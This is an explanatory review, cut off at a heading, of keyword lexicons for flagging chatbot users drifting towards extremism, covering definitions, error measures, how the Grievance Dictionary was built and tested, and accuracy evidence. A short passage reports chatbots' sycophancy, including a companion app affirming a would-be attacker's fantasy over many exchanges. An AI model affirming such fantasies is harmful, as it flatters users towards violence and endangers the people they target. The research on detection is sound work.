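# Keyword lexicons as a way to flag AI chat users at risk of radicalisation

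## What is a radicalisation lexicon, and what would it be asked to do in a chatbot?

A keyword lexicon is a list of words and phrases that a computer program looks for in a text. Some lists give strong terms more weight than weak ones. The program adds up what it finds, and the total serves as evidence about the text or its author. For two decades researchers and security bodies have used such lists to look for extremist material and its supporters online, mostly in public posts. A chatbot company would run a radicalisation lexicon over private conversations to flag users who may be on their way into an extremist movement, so that it could act.

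An invented lexicon might have four entries: "traitors" (1 point), "our people" (1), "invaders" (2) and "day of reckoning" (3). Any text that scores four or more gets a flag, an automated mark that leads to a further step such as staff review. One user scores six by writing: "The traitors let the invaders in, and the day of reckoning is coming." A student scores five by writing: "My essay is about a manifesto that calls migrants 'invaders' and promises a 'day of reckoning'. Why did readers find it persuasive?" A third user scores zero by writing: "Nobody at work talks to me any more. I've been listening to some guys online who explain why, and they're the only ones who make sense." The lexicon flags the first user, who sounds committed already, and the student, but it misses the third user, whom a prevention worker might most want to talk to.

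Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2022) reviewed 64 papers in *A survey on extremism analysis using natural language processing* and described in general terms the trade-off of using lexicons, which they call dictionaries. A lexicon can group many terms under one concept, but it misses every word its makers left out and becomes outdated as people change the way they talk.

### Radicalisation and extremism

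Radicalisation is the process by which a person adopts extremist beliefs and, in some cases, comes to support or use violence. Researchers agree on little beyond this rough description. Mutton, Lewis and Marsden (2023), in *Online Radicalisation*, cite a count in which only nine of 43 studies of "online radicalisation" defined the term, and those nine defined it in various ways. Mutton and colleagues distinguish cognitive radicalisation, a change in beliefs and ideas, from behavioural radicalisation, a change in conduct that may or may not include violence.

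Definitions also differ on where the process starts. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2023), a review of 51 detection studies, quotes the European Union (EU) definition, which covers movement towards an ideology that "accepts, uses or condones violence". The definition in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, starts earlier. It includes people who adopt conspiracy theories and align their identity with them, with support for violence as a possible later step. So a man who has built his life around the belief that a secret group runs his country, but who abhors violence, is radicalising by ISD's definition and probably not by the EU's. Whoever writes a lexicon has to choose a definition, and the choice affects which words go on the list and how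 many users count as true cases when somebody later checks the results.

Extremism is also defined in different ways. Govers and colleagues find two main types of definition. The first covers beliefs far outside what a society broadly accepts. Their example is the definition used by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They point out that this type would include a peaceful civil rights movement in a society not yet ready for it. The second type, which includes the rules of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, ties extremism to direct or indirect support for politically motivated violence against civilians. Torregrosa and colleagues define extremism as an ideological movement against a society's democratic and ethical values, whether or not it turns violent.

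Some researchers treat "radicalisation" and "extremism" as synonyms. Others see no necessary connection, since "radical" was first used in the 18th century for opponents of the establishment, who could be democrats. Still others use "radicalisation" for the psychological process that comes before involvement in extremism. This last usage is the practical one for a chatbot because it includes people who are moving towards extremism but are not yet involved in it. An at-risk user is then someone who may be in that process, as distinct from someone who is researching it, quoting it, writing fiction about it or already committed.

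### Three tasks under one name

Researchers who say they detect radicalisation may be doing any of three things. They may be classifying posts or web pages as extremist or not. They may be identifying people who already support a movement, usually from what those people post and whom they follow. Or they may be trying to identify people who are being drawn into a movement but do not yet support it.

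Most published work does one of the first two. *Solutions to Detect and Analyze Online Radicalization* (Correa and Sureka, 2013) surveyed 40 papers from 2003 to 2011 and sorted what the detection systems produced into content, users and communities. "Users" meant people who were already active. In one of the studies it describes, Sureka and others started from 60 YouTube users and followed friendships, comments and subscriptions to find 98 more, with an average precision of 88%. *Applying Social Media Intelligence for Predicting and Identifying On-line Radicalization* (Agarwal, 2015) divided the field the same way. Neither survey has a category for somebody in transition.

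Little had changed when Torregrosa and colleagues searched the literature in January 2021. In more than half of the 64 papers they reviewed, researchers trained a program to classify, typically to tell extremist content or users from non-extremist ones. In five papers, researchers tried to predict something else. Three of these dealt with change in people: how radicalisation unfolds, how behaviour shifts among the members of a group, and how likely a person is to adopt the vocabulary of the jihadist movement Islamic State (ISIS). The other two dealt with predicting daily levels of online recruitment and which videos extremist groups were likely to raid.

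A chatbot company that wants to catch radicalisation early needs to identify people who are being drawn in. Most published research bears on this problem only indirectly, partly because detectors of at-risk people are harder to check than detectors of content. Researchers can check a content detector by asking people to read and label the texts. To check a detector of at-risk people, they need to know what happened to each person afterwards, which a text rarely contains. Mutton and colleagues judge the evidence on identifying people at risk of behavioural radicalisation from their online activity to be "comparatively weak".

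### A flag on a message, a conversation or a user

A company also has to decide whether to flag messages, conversations or users. A flag on a message is based on that message alone, as in the invented example above. A flag on a conversation takes into account the whole exchange, so the student's request for help with an essay can count in the student's favour. A flag on a user draws on many conversations over weeks or months, so the company has to keep those conversations and link them to one account.

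Radicalisation is a process, which is a reason to examine longer stretches of text. Dukić and colleagues put scripted prompts to ten chatbots and companion apps and graded about 1,800 replies for risk on a scale from one to five. The mainstream systems' average score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, and the harm often built up over several replies rather than coming from any single one. The researchers graded only the chatbots' replies, but a detector that reads users' messages one at a time faces much the same difficulty.

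Longer stretches of messages, though, give a lexicon more chances to flag an innocent user. Suppose that a lexicon wrongly flags one innocent message in 100, and that a company flags any user with at least one flagged message. If the errors were independent, an innocent user who sent 100 messages would have a 63% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice they are not independent, because some users, such as history teachers, will trigger the same entries repeatedly and others will never trigger any. The example still shows why the error rate for messages cannot be used as the error rate for users.

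### How to count the mistakes

Four measures recur throughout the literature. They can be defined with an invented example in which a lexicon scans 100 texts, 20 of which are actually extremist.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not extremist | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct (16 of 24, or 67%). Recall is the share of true cases that get a flag (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of innocent texts that get a flag (8 of 80, or 10%). Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate (90%). The base rate is the share of all texts that are true cases (20 of 100, or 20%).

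Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same eight mistakes. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, while the false-positive rate is the share of innocent texts that are flagged. In the example, a third of all flags are wrong even though only one innocent text in ten is flagged, and precision gets worse as the base rate falls. Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, which is 88% here. Accuracy can make a detector look much better than it is, since a program that never flagged anything would score 80% on the same texts. The F-measure, or F1 score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is about 73% in the table, and would be zero for a program that finds no true cases.

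### From forum word lists to language models

Systematic research on automated detection began in the early 2000s. The first symposium on "intelligence and security informatics", the field's main meeting place, was held in Arizona in 2003, and publicly funded projects tracked the websites, blogs and forums of jihadist groups and of racist and white-supremacist groups in the United States. Analysts at police agencies and monitoring organisations searched this material by hand, using keywords they chose themselves. Correa and Sureka, drawing on work from 2003, warn that keyword searches return many false positives and much off-topic material. Partly for that reason, the most common automated method of the decade relied more on hyperlinks than on words. A program started from known extremist sites and followed their links, and experts then removed the irrelevant pages.

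Researchers then moved from blogs to social media. In Agarwal's count of data sources by year, YouTube appears in 2008, blogs disappear after 2009, and Twitter goes from no papers in 2011 to six in 2012 and seven in 2013. Agarwal lists "keyword-based flagging" among the most widely used techniques, but considers searching by keyword "overwhelmingly impractical" on platforms of that size. The rise of Islamic State prompted a surge of research. Most of the papers that Torregrosa and colleagues reviewed date from 2015 or later, with jihadism by far the most frequent subject and Twitter the most common source of data.

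The same survey gives the best measure of how common word lists have been. Of the 64 papers, 37.5% used dictionaries. Half used term frequency, a count of how often each word occurs, and 28% used n-grams, which are runs of neighbouring words treated as one unit. About 37% used sentiment scoring, which rates how positive or negative a text is. These categories overlap because most papers combined several methods. The most prominent ready-made dictionary was Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. Psychologists built it to study states of mind through vocabulary, and extremism researchers later adopted it. Lexicons have therefore been an ordinary tool in this field, but researchers who trained a program to classify texts used n-grams more often than dictionaries.

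Trained classifiers are almost as old as keyword searches. In 2004, Greevy and Smeaton trained one to recognise racist texts using a support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples how to separate two classes. After 2015, programs became able to use more context. Govers and colleagues report that in reviews before that year, neural networks had F1 scores 5 to 20% lower than simpler methods. In their comparison, transformers, the later family of language models that includes BERT and the models behind today's chatbots, perform best on text. A transformer can act as a contextual classifier, which judges a whole passage, whereas a lexicon only checks for its entries. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024) tested large language models on identifying and explaining extremist material, and *IYKYK* (2025) applied them to "cryptolects", the coded vocabularies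 extremists use to recognise one another, which are hard to keep current in a fixed list.

### Why the question has reached AI assistants

Nearly all of this work concerned writing that other people could see, but Dukić and colleagues describe conversations with an assistant as "closed loops", meaning private, sustained, one-to-one exchanges in which nobody else is present to object. A user can air a grievance and get a fluent, sympathetic answer. Chatbots also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. In the 2021 case of a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor, a companion app affirmed his fantasy over many exchanges without ever openly advocating terrorism. In *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, an article for the extremism and technology research network GNET, Allen (2025) considers radicalisation by chatbot plausible but "exceedingly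 rare".

Companies already look for violence in these conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within six weeks in 2026. One had named the company's chief executive as his target, and the other had said she would shoot up a sheriff's office. Outside pressure is growing too, particularly since the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, which the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that in December a coalition of American prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against users planning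 gun violence.

An explicit threat is much easier to detect than a slow change of outlook. Dukić and colleagues nevertheless want companies to build ways of calming a conversation down, or referring a user to help, "below the threshold of imminent harm", which requires companies to notice the user first. There is little research on this earlier stage. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, found few studies of long conversations on extremist themes and little work on how chatbots engage with the process of radicalisation. Their own benchmark, Elevate, simulates vulnerable users and grades how chatbots respond, so it does not test whether anyone can identify a real at-risk user among all the others.

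Even in those simulations, the experts could not agree on where the risk begins. Rice told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that people agreed less on what harm looks like as the team moved from attack planning towards grievance and curiosity. The team therefore required only a majority of judges, not all of them, to fail a chatbot's conversation.

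## How is a lexicon built, and how does it score a text?

The makers of a lexicon choose its words and decide how much each one counts. Makers of extremism lexicons often say little about how they did this, but *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2021) describes step by step how the lexicon of the same name was built. The lexicon was made for threat assessment, which means judging whether somebody who has written something menacing is likely to act on it. It covers violence that grows out of a grievance, whatever the ideology, including terrorism, school shootings and attacks on politicians.

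### Choosing the categories

The researchers first asked 21 threat-assessment professionals, with 16 years' experience on average, what they look for in a text when judging whether its writer will carry out a threat. The professionals answered in their own words. The lead author sorted their answers into 79 categories, then kept the 22 that a list of words could plausibly represent. These include planning, weaponry, murder, grievance, loneliness, paranoia, fixation and "soldier".

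The professionals also mentioned incoherence, unusual grammar, the number of messages a person has sent and whether the text names a target. None of these is among the dictionary's 22 categories, so it covers only part of what the professionals said they use. They were also asked about threats, and a question about people drifting towards a movement might well have produced other categories.

### Collecting and expanding the words

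The first entries in a category are its seed words. Thirteen PhD students wrote down every word that came to mind for each category, 1,951 in all. Van der Vegt and colleagues concede that the students, who were not known to have violent thoughts, may have been unfamiliar with much of the vocabulary of attack planning.

Even people who know a subject are bad at thinking of keywords for it. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, gave 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates, a sample from 10,000 tweets containing the word "healthcare". They asked for keywords that would pick out the tweets about Obamacare, the American health insurance reform. The median list had eight words. The participants listed 149 different words in total, 66% of which appeared on only one list. No two lists were the same. When the researchers repeated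 the exercise with the Boston Marathon bombing, the median list had seven words, and 59% of the different words appeared on only one list.

These differences between keyword lists can change a study's findings. King and colleagues used each of the 43 bombing lists to collect tweets and measured the average mood of each set. Some lists made the public conversation look very negative, and others made it look fairly positive.

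Almost all the words that participants missed were obviously relevant once someone else suggested them. King and colleagues conclude that people are poor at recalling keywords but excellent at recognising them, and recommend that a computer propose words and a person choose among them. Van der Vegt and colleagues did much the same, expanding the students' list with two tools and then asking people to judge the results.

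One tool was WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For "knife" it supplies "dagger", "machete" and "shiv". The other was a set of word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector, which a program learns from the contexts in which the word appears. Words that turn up in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

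cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers used embeddings from GloVe, a model trained on six billion words of text, to add the ten nearest neighbours of every seed word. After removing duplicates, they had 24,322 candidates.

Words that appear in similar contexts do not always have similar meanings. "Love" and "hate", for example, fit into many of the same sentences. Automatic expansion therefore adds some words that do not belong in the lexicon.

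### Rating and stemming

To remove these, the team paid 2,318 native English speakers to rate how well words fitted their categories, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (perfectly). Each person rated 100 words, and each word received at least seven ratings. The team discarded ratings from anyone who failed an attention check and dropped words that at least half the raters did not know. The rule about unknown words removed only 0.39% of the words. It would work poorly for a lexicon of extremist slang, because most people do not know the slang.

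The ratings measure how strongly a word such as "ammo" suggests weaponry to an ordinary reader. The team did not derive them from the histories of violent people, so they do not show how likely a person who writes "ammo" is to be dangerous.

The next step was stemming, which cuts off word endings so that related forms count as one entry. "Friends" and "friendship" both become "friend". The researchers used Porter's algorithm, a standard set of rules for English, and averaged the ratings for each stem. This left 20,502 entries, some in more than one category. The program stems each incoming text the same way. Stemming produces more matches, but it also merges words that are only loosely related. For example, "arms", meaning weapons, becomes "arm".

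### Three ways to score the same text

Van der Vegt and colleagues offer three versions of the finished dictionary. The strictest keeps only the 3,643 words with an average rating of at least 7, and a looser one keeps the 7,588 words rated at least 5. Both score a text by proportion:

category score = matches in the category ÷ all words in the text

The third version keeps all 20,502 words and uses their ratings as weights:

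category score = sum of the matched words' ratings ÷ number of matches

The authors recommend the dictionary only for texts of 25 words or more. Many messages to a chatbot are only about ten words long, and in a ten-word message a single match gives a proportion of 10%.

The choice of formula can change which text looks worse. Take an invented lexicon with seven weighted entries: "kill" (10), "attack" (9), "enemy" (7), "betray" (7), "soldier" (6), "humiliate" (6) and "unfair" (5). The first text comes from a history essay:

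"In the spring of 1916 the army expected the enemy to attack along the river. Historians still disagree about why the generals waited so long, and about how many soldiers the delay killed before the weather finally turned in June."

The second is a complaint about work:

"My manager betrayed me. She humiliated me in front of the team and gave my project to her friend, which is unfair, and nobody cares."

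| | History essay | Complaint | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 40 | 25 | |
| Matches | enemy, attack, soldiers, killed | betrayed, humiliated, unfair | |
| Simple count | 4 | 3 | Essay |
| Proportion | 10% | 12% | Complaint |
| Average weight | 8.0 | 6.0 | Essay |

The essay has more matches partly because it is longer. The complaint scores higher once length is taken into account, but the essay scores higher on average weight because its matched words are more violent. Both texts are harmless. Average weight also does not reflect how rare the matches are. A 1,000-word letter that contained "killed" once, and no other entry, would score 10, higher than either text.

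*Instruments and Tools to Identify Radical Textual Content* describes PREVISION, a set of programs for police forces. With an unweighted list of words such as "brother" and "fight", two of its test messages both score 0.05. With a weighted list of phrases, they score 0.6 and 0.7, and listed phrases make up 8% of one message and 29% of the other. The weighted list gives "dear mujahid brother" a weight of 0.6 and "i am a holy warrior of the islamic state" a weight of 0.8, while ordinary religious expressions such as "allah akbar" are marked neutral and carry no weight. Long phrases are less ambiguous than single words, but far fewer texts contain them.

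None of these formulas accounts for how the writer uses a word. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) illustrates this with the word "threat", which can express a warning ("They threatened us"), report what somebody else said ("The article quoted the threat") or reject it ("We condemn these threats"). The paper also gives the example of "Tomorrow, they will answer for it", which can be menacing without containing any obvious dictionary term.

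### Setting a threshold

A score leads to a flag only if somebody sets a threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 11% on the proportion would flag only the complaint, and a threshold of 7 on the average weight would flag only the essay. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so it can raise both recall and the false-positive rate.

Van der Vegt and colleagues do not set a threshold for flagging a text. They recommend the dictionary more for measuring language than for prediction, and expect a professional to read its scores alongside everything else known about a case. Their data show why a threshold would be hard to choose. About 18% of the words in ordinary blog and forum posts match at least one category. In another comparison, the same volunteers wrote both abusive messages to politicians and essays recording their passing thoughts. The essays scored about three times as high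 on "grievance" (1.71% of words against 0.56%), so a threshold on that category would tend to flag the essays before the abusive messages.

PREVISION has a cruder rule for automatic web searches. It analyses only texts that contain a "main trigger", such as "black flag". This saves a great deal of computing, but the search will miss any propaganda that lacks a main trigger and may pick up texts by fans of the punk band Black Flag.

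### Do the words in a category belong together?

If "wrong", "disappointed" and "injustice" all measure grievance, texts that use one of them often should tend to use the others too. Cronbach's alpha measures how far this is true. For a category of *k* words it is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' separate variances ÷ variance of their total)

Here a word's variance is how much its share of the text differs from one text to another. Alpha is close to 1 if the words rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Psychologists usually want a questionnaire to have an alpha of at least 0.70.

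Van der Vegt and colleagues calculated alpha on novels, film reviews, Reddit posts and texts from experiments on lying. The average across the 22 categories was 0.26. Alpha was highest for "soldier", at 0.37, compared with 0.16 for "grievance" and 0.12 for "fixation". In the preprint (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2020), the average was 0.30 and the figure for "grievance" was 0.15.

Word lists can be expected to have a lower alpha than questionnaires, because a questionnaire asks about the same thing several times, while a writer who has called something unfair doesn't need to add that it is unjust. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a psychology dictionary that extremism researchers adopted, had an average alpha of only 0.34 in its 2015 version. Still, 0.26 is very low for lists this long, because alpha tends to rise with the number of words. The strict version has about 166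 words per category. If all the words had equal variance, an alpha of 0.26 would mean an average correlation of about 0.002 between two words.

Two users with the same "grievance" score may therefore have used entirely different words about unrelated things. A low alpha makes it risky to read the score as the amount of grievance a person feels, though the list may still be useful for telling one kind of text from another. Van der Vegt and colleagues themselves say that nobody has yet tested whether, for example, jealous people use more words from the jealousy category.

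### Other ways to make a list

LIWC is the main general-purpose alternative. Its current version, LIWC-22, sorts more than 12,000 words, stems, phrases and emoticons into over 100 categories and reports the percentage of a text that falls into each. Extremism researchers mostly look at its categories for anger, emotion and power, and at words such as "they", which they take as a sign of "us versus them" thinking.

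Hunter and Grant (2025), in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, checked 15 of these categories by hand on posts from a white nationalist forum. Everything LIWC counted as anger was anger, but it found only 10 of the 24 angry expressions, a recall of 42%. Recall for power was 45%, partly because the list lacked words such as "fight". Grammatical categories had the opposite problem of false matches, and half of the words LIWC counted as auxiliary verbs were not used as auxiliary verbs. The sample was only 2,771 words from eight users, so these percentages are rough. LIWC's developers reply that such mistakes matter less in large amounts of text. That is reasonable if the mistakes are random, but a list that lacks a community's favourite words will miss them in any amount of text.

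Researchers can instead write a list for one movement. *The Angry Echo Chamber* uses a dictionary of 174 words drawn from the forums of incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The dictionary contains violent verbs, names of weapons and insults such as "femoids" and "roasties", which few outsiders would think of. Such lists date quickly, which is partly why van der Vegt and colleagues kept the Grievance Dictionary general, although it may miss a movement's slang as a result.

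A third approach is to extract the words from a movement's own propaganda. Nouh, Nurse and Goldsmith (2019), in *Understanding the Radical Mind*, did this with *Dabiq*, the English-language online magazine of Islamic State. They scored every sequence of one, two or three words by TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", and kept the highest scorers. In its standard form the score of a term *t* in a document *d* is:

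TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is how often the term occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents in the collection and df(t) is the number that contain the term. Suppose a collection has 100 articles. A word that occurs five times in one article and appears in ten of the 100 scores 5 × ln(10), or about 11.5, for that article. A word that occurs eight times in the same article but appears in 80 of the 100 scores only 8 × ln(1.25), or about 1.8. "The" scores zero because it appears in all of them.

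TF-IDF is quick and finds words that no expert would have remembered. But a movement's most typical word will score zero if it appears in every article, unless the collection includes ordinary texts for comparison. Propaganda may also be a poor guide to how supporters write. When Nouh and colleagues used only TF-IDF terms from a propaganda magazine to tell pro-Islamic State tweets from others, they got 52% right in one test and 56% in another. With embeddings learned from the same magazine, they got 81% and 73%. The two- and three-word sequences contributed little, which the researchers attributed to the difference in style between magazine articles and tweets.

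### Why anyone still uses word lists

A lexicon is cheap to run because it needs no labelled training examples and little computing power. King and colleagues note that keyword classifiers are much faster than statistical ones. Building a careful list costs more, as the 2,318 paid raters show, but van der Vegt and colleagues have made their list freely available.

The bigger advantage is that anyone can see what caused a flag, which is much harder with embeddings. A reviewer could show the history student the four words behind the essay's score, and the student could answer that they describe a battle in 1916. PREVISION highlights the matching phrases so that police officers can disagree with its ranking. King and colleagues accept that a keyword list may make more mistakes than a statistical classifier, but a user can understand the mistakes and fix them by adding or deleting a word. Van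 der Vegt and colleagues point to ALGO-CARE, a British framework for algorithms in policing, under which decision rules should be explainable.

Outsiders can also check a list if they can see it. Hunter and Grant noticed that LIWC had missed a racial slur 20 times in their sample, and traced this to a misspelling in its word list, which users can download. They could not check LIWC's summary scores, such as "clout", because the company does not publish the formulas.

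Publishing a list makes it easier to evade. Some fringe communities already change their wording to get past social media filters, according to van der Vegt and colleagues. A chatbot company could keep its list private and show flagged users only the words that matched in their own messages. Those users could then contest the flag, although people who shared their matched words with each other could gradually reconstruct the list.

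## How accurately do lexicons pick out extremist text?

In English-language tests, lexicons easily distinguish terrorist manifestos from ordinary blog posts. They are much less accurate when harmless texts use the same words as extremist ones, or when researchers train a lexicon-based classifier on one kind of text and test it on another. Part of the evidence comes from hate speech (abuse of people for characteristics such as race or religion), because researchers have far more labelled examples of it than of extremist text. Hate speech is an imperfect stand-in for extremism, since recruiters can write without slurs and many people who use slurs belong to no movement.

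### A broad list and a hand-picked one

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, tested Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for the terms, collected 85.4 million tweets by the 33,458 users they found, and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three paid workers labelled each sampled tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told the workers to consider the context and not to treat any word as proof by itself.

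Most of the workers chose "hate speech" for only 5% of the tweets, and all of them chose it for 1.3%. A program that flagged every tweet with a Hatebase term would therefore have had a precision of about 5% on this sample. Another 76% of the tweets were offensive but not hateful, and about 17% were neither. Some of the harmless tweets were in the sample because Hatebase lists words such as "bird" and "charlie". The test doesn't measure recall, because every tweet in the sample contained a listed term.

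Pruning a lexicon and combining it with other filters can give much more accurate results. ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Lingo*, also started from Hatebase, but went through it five times and removed entries with innocent uses, such as "pancake". The shortened list still picked up tweets that condemned hate speech, so they added two models from Google's Perspective service, which rate how toxic a comment is and how likely it is to be an attack on another commenter. They also kept only tweets that mentioned another account and contained a word such as "you". This left 28,318 tweets. When annotators read a sample of these attacks on individuals, with a few hundred tweets from other sources mixed in, they labelled 97.8% as hate speech. The figure was 95.6% for a second collection, of hatred towards whole groups, but most of those tweets came from datasets that other researchers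 had already labelled.

The 97.8% figure came from the hand-picked words combined with extra filters, and nobody measured how much hate speech those filters threw away. The two studies may also have counted different things as hate speech. Nearly three-quarters of the tweets in the collection of attacks on individuals fall under gender or disability, while Davidson and colleagues noticed that their own workers tended to treat sexist words as merely offensive. That difference could explain some of the gap between 5% and 97.8%.

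Davidson and colleagues advise anyone who must use a lexicon to choose a small, precise one over a large one with higher recall. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (Srba, Lenzini and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that a lexicon can be precise if it is not too broad, but will have low recall.

### The Grievance Dictionary's four tests

Van der Vegt and colleagues tested their Grievance Dictionary on texts closer to extremism. They used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns from labelled examples which scores are typical of each class. It received a text's scores on the dictionary's 22 categories, on 55 LIWC categories, or on both.

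The program's first task was to tell lone-actor terrorists' manifestos from ordinary writing. The researchers cut 22 manifestos into 4,572 excerpts of 100 words and used 680,792 posts from blogs and a general forum for comparison. The second task was to tell the same excerpts from 461,950 posts on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The third was to tell volunteers' abusive messages to politicians from the same people's essays, with 789 texts of each kind. For the fourth, the researchers trained the program on manifestos and blog posts, then tested it on 500 Stormfront posts and 500 ordinary forum posts. This task comes closest to real use, in which an agency would train a program on known terrorists' writing and then search unfamiliar material.

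| Task | Scores used | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos or ordinary posts | Dictionary | 97% | 17% | 94% |
| | Dictionary and LIWC | 99% | 43% | 98% |
| Manifestos or Stormfront posts | Dictionary | 93% | 12% | 92% |
| | Dictionary and LIWC | 96% | 20% | 99% |
| Abuse or essays | Dictionary | 78% | 74% | 87% |
| | Dictionary and LIWC | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Trained on manifestos and blogs, tested on forums | Dictionary | 55% | 53% | 100% |
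| | Dictionary and LIWC | 51% | 56% | 6% |

On the fourth task, the program did little better than chance. With the dictionary alone, it flagged every Stormfront post but also 90% of the ordinary ones. With LIWC added, it flagged very few posts, including only 6% of the Stormfront ones. Van der Vegt and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is not yet suitable for classifying texts from a new setting.

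Much of the high accuracy on the first two tasks comes from differences in subject matter. The average score for "soldier" was 0.11 in the manifestos, 0.02 on Stormfront and 0.01 in ordinary posts. As van der Vegt and colleagues acknowledge, it is not very hard to tell a manifesto about an attack from a blog post about a hobby. They would rather compare violent texts by people who later carried out attacks with equally violent texts by people who did not, but there is too little material from known attackers. The 4,572 excerpts also come from only 22 writers. If excerpts from the same manifesto appeared in both the training and the test data, the program could have scored well partly by learning how those writers write.

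The results for single categories are less encouraging for early detection. The manifestos scored clearly higher than Stormfront posts on "soldier" and "threat" (a standardised difference of 0.74 for each, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large). The difference for "grievance" was only 0.08, and the Stormfront posts scored higher on "loneliness" and "desperation". In the comparison of abuse with essays, the dictionary's five most useful categories were paranoia, grievance, frustration, fixation and desperation. The harmless essays scored higher on all five, so the program identified abuse partly by its lower grievance scores.

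### How 99% accuracy can go with 43% precision

Ordinary posts outnumbered manifesto excerpts by 149 to one in the first task, so even a tiny error rate produced thousands of false flags. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto excerpts | 4,480 | 92 | 4,572 |
| Ordinary posts | 5,940 | 674,852 | 680,792 |

The program wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary posts, but that is still 5,940 posts, more than the total number of excerpts. Precision is 4,480 ÷ (4,480 + 5,940), or 43%. Accuracy is 99.1% because the program correctly left 674,852 ordinary posts unflagged, although a program that never flagged anything would have reached 99.3%.

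Against Stormfront, the false-positive rate was about 4%, which gives some 18,500 false flags alongside 4,500 correct ones, or a precision of 20%. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe balancing the two classes in these tasks, but their precision figures only make sense if they tested on the full collections. Precision is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of texts tested. With equal numbers of each kind of text, the same error rates would have produced a precision of about 99% in the first task and 96% in the second.

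### Harmless texts that contain listed words

Words from a jihadist lexicon may also appear in a reporter's account of an attack, a historian's quotation from a manifesto, a worshipper's prayer or a former member's warning to others. Fernandez and Alani, in *Contextual Semantics for Radicalisation Detection on Twitter*, call word-matching "highly inaccurate" for news, harmless religious language and speech that opposes extremism.

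Fernandez and Alani examined more than 114,000 tweets that contained terms associated with radicalisation. Pro-Islamic State users had posted about 17,000 of them, and general Twitter users had posted the other 97,000. A program that flagged any tweet with a listed term would have flagged them all, with a precision of about 15%. Fernandez and Alani instead modelled the context in which each term appeared. The two groups used the same terms in different contexts, and classifiers that used this information outperformed those that ignored it. However, the labels applied to users rather than individual tweets, so a supporter's tweet counted as radical whatever it was about.

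Like lexicons, trained classifiers can mislabel harmless text if they rely on single words. Davidson and colleagues' classifier wrongly labelled a tweet that praised the casting of an openly gay actor, apparently because it contained words that can also be used as insults. The paid workers made a similar mistake when they labelled as hate speech a tweet that called for a boycott of a sports team because its name was a racist slur. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers had read too quickly.

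### Extremist texts that contain no listed words

Some of the most hostile tweets in the same study contained no slur. One said that anyone who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States, and the classifier labelled it as neither hateful nor offensive.

To find out how common such texts are, researchers need a sample that was not chosen by keyword. A random sample is expensive to label, because fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful. So in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) trained several models on five older datasets, ran them over a large random collection of tweets, and sampled from the tweets that at least one model rated as likely to be hateful. Annotators labelled 4,999 of these, and the researchers discarded 274 with inconsistent labels, which left 4,725.

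About one in eight of the hateful tweets contained no word from a list that combined Hatebase with a dictionary of swear words. The real share may well be higher. The models used to find hateful tweets were trained mostly on tweets that other researchers had found by keyword, so they were probably better at spotting hate speech that contained the keywords.

Extremist groups also use coded vocabularies, which include ordinary words with hidden meanings, and this makes their text harder to pick out. *IYKYK* draws on 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and a forum for incels. A statistical method selected 3,050 candidate words for each forum, and specialists confirmed that 399 of the Stormfront words and 1,401 of the incel forum words marked a writer as an insider.

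The incel vocabulary grows quickly because users keep combining the same few word parts. Seven of these parts account for 570 of the 1,401 words. A lexicon that searched for the parts could catch new compounds, though some of the parts also occur in everyday words. Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are harder to guess. The vocabulary changes over time on both forums, and the researchers found existing lexicons either small or out of date.

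People use insider words to show that they belong, including when they are chatting about something harmless, so even an up-to-date list of these words would match some harmless text. A match is better evidence that the writer knows a community's language than that the text is extremist.

### Tests that partly measure the keywords

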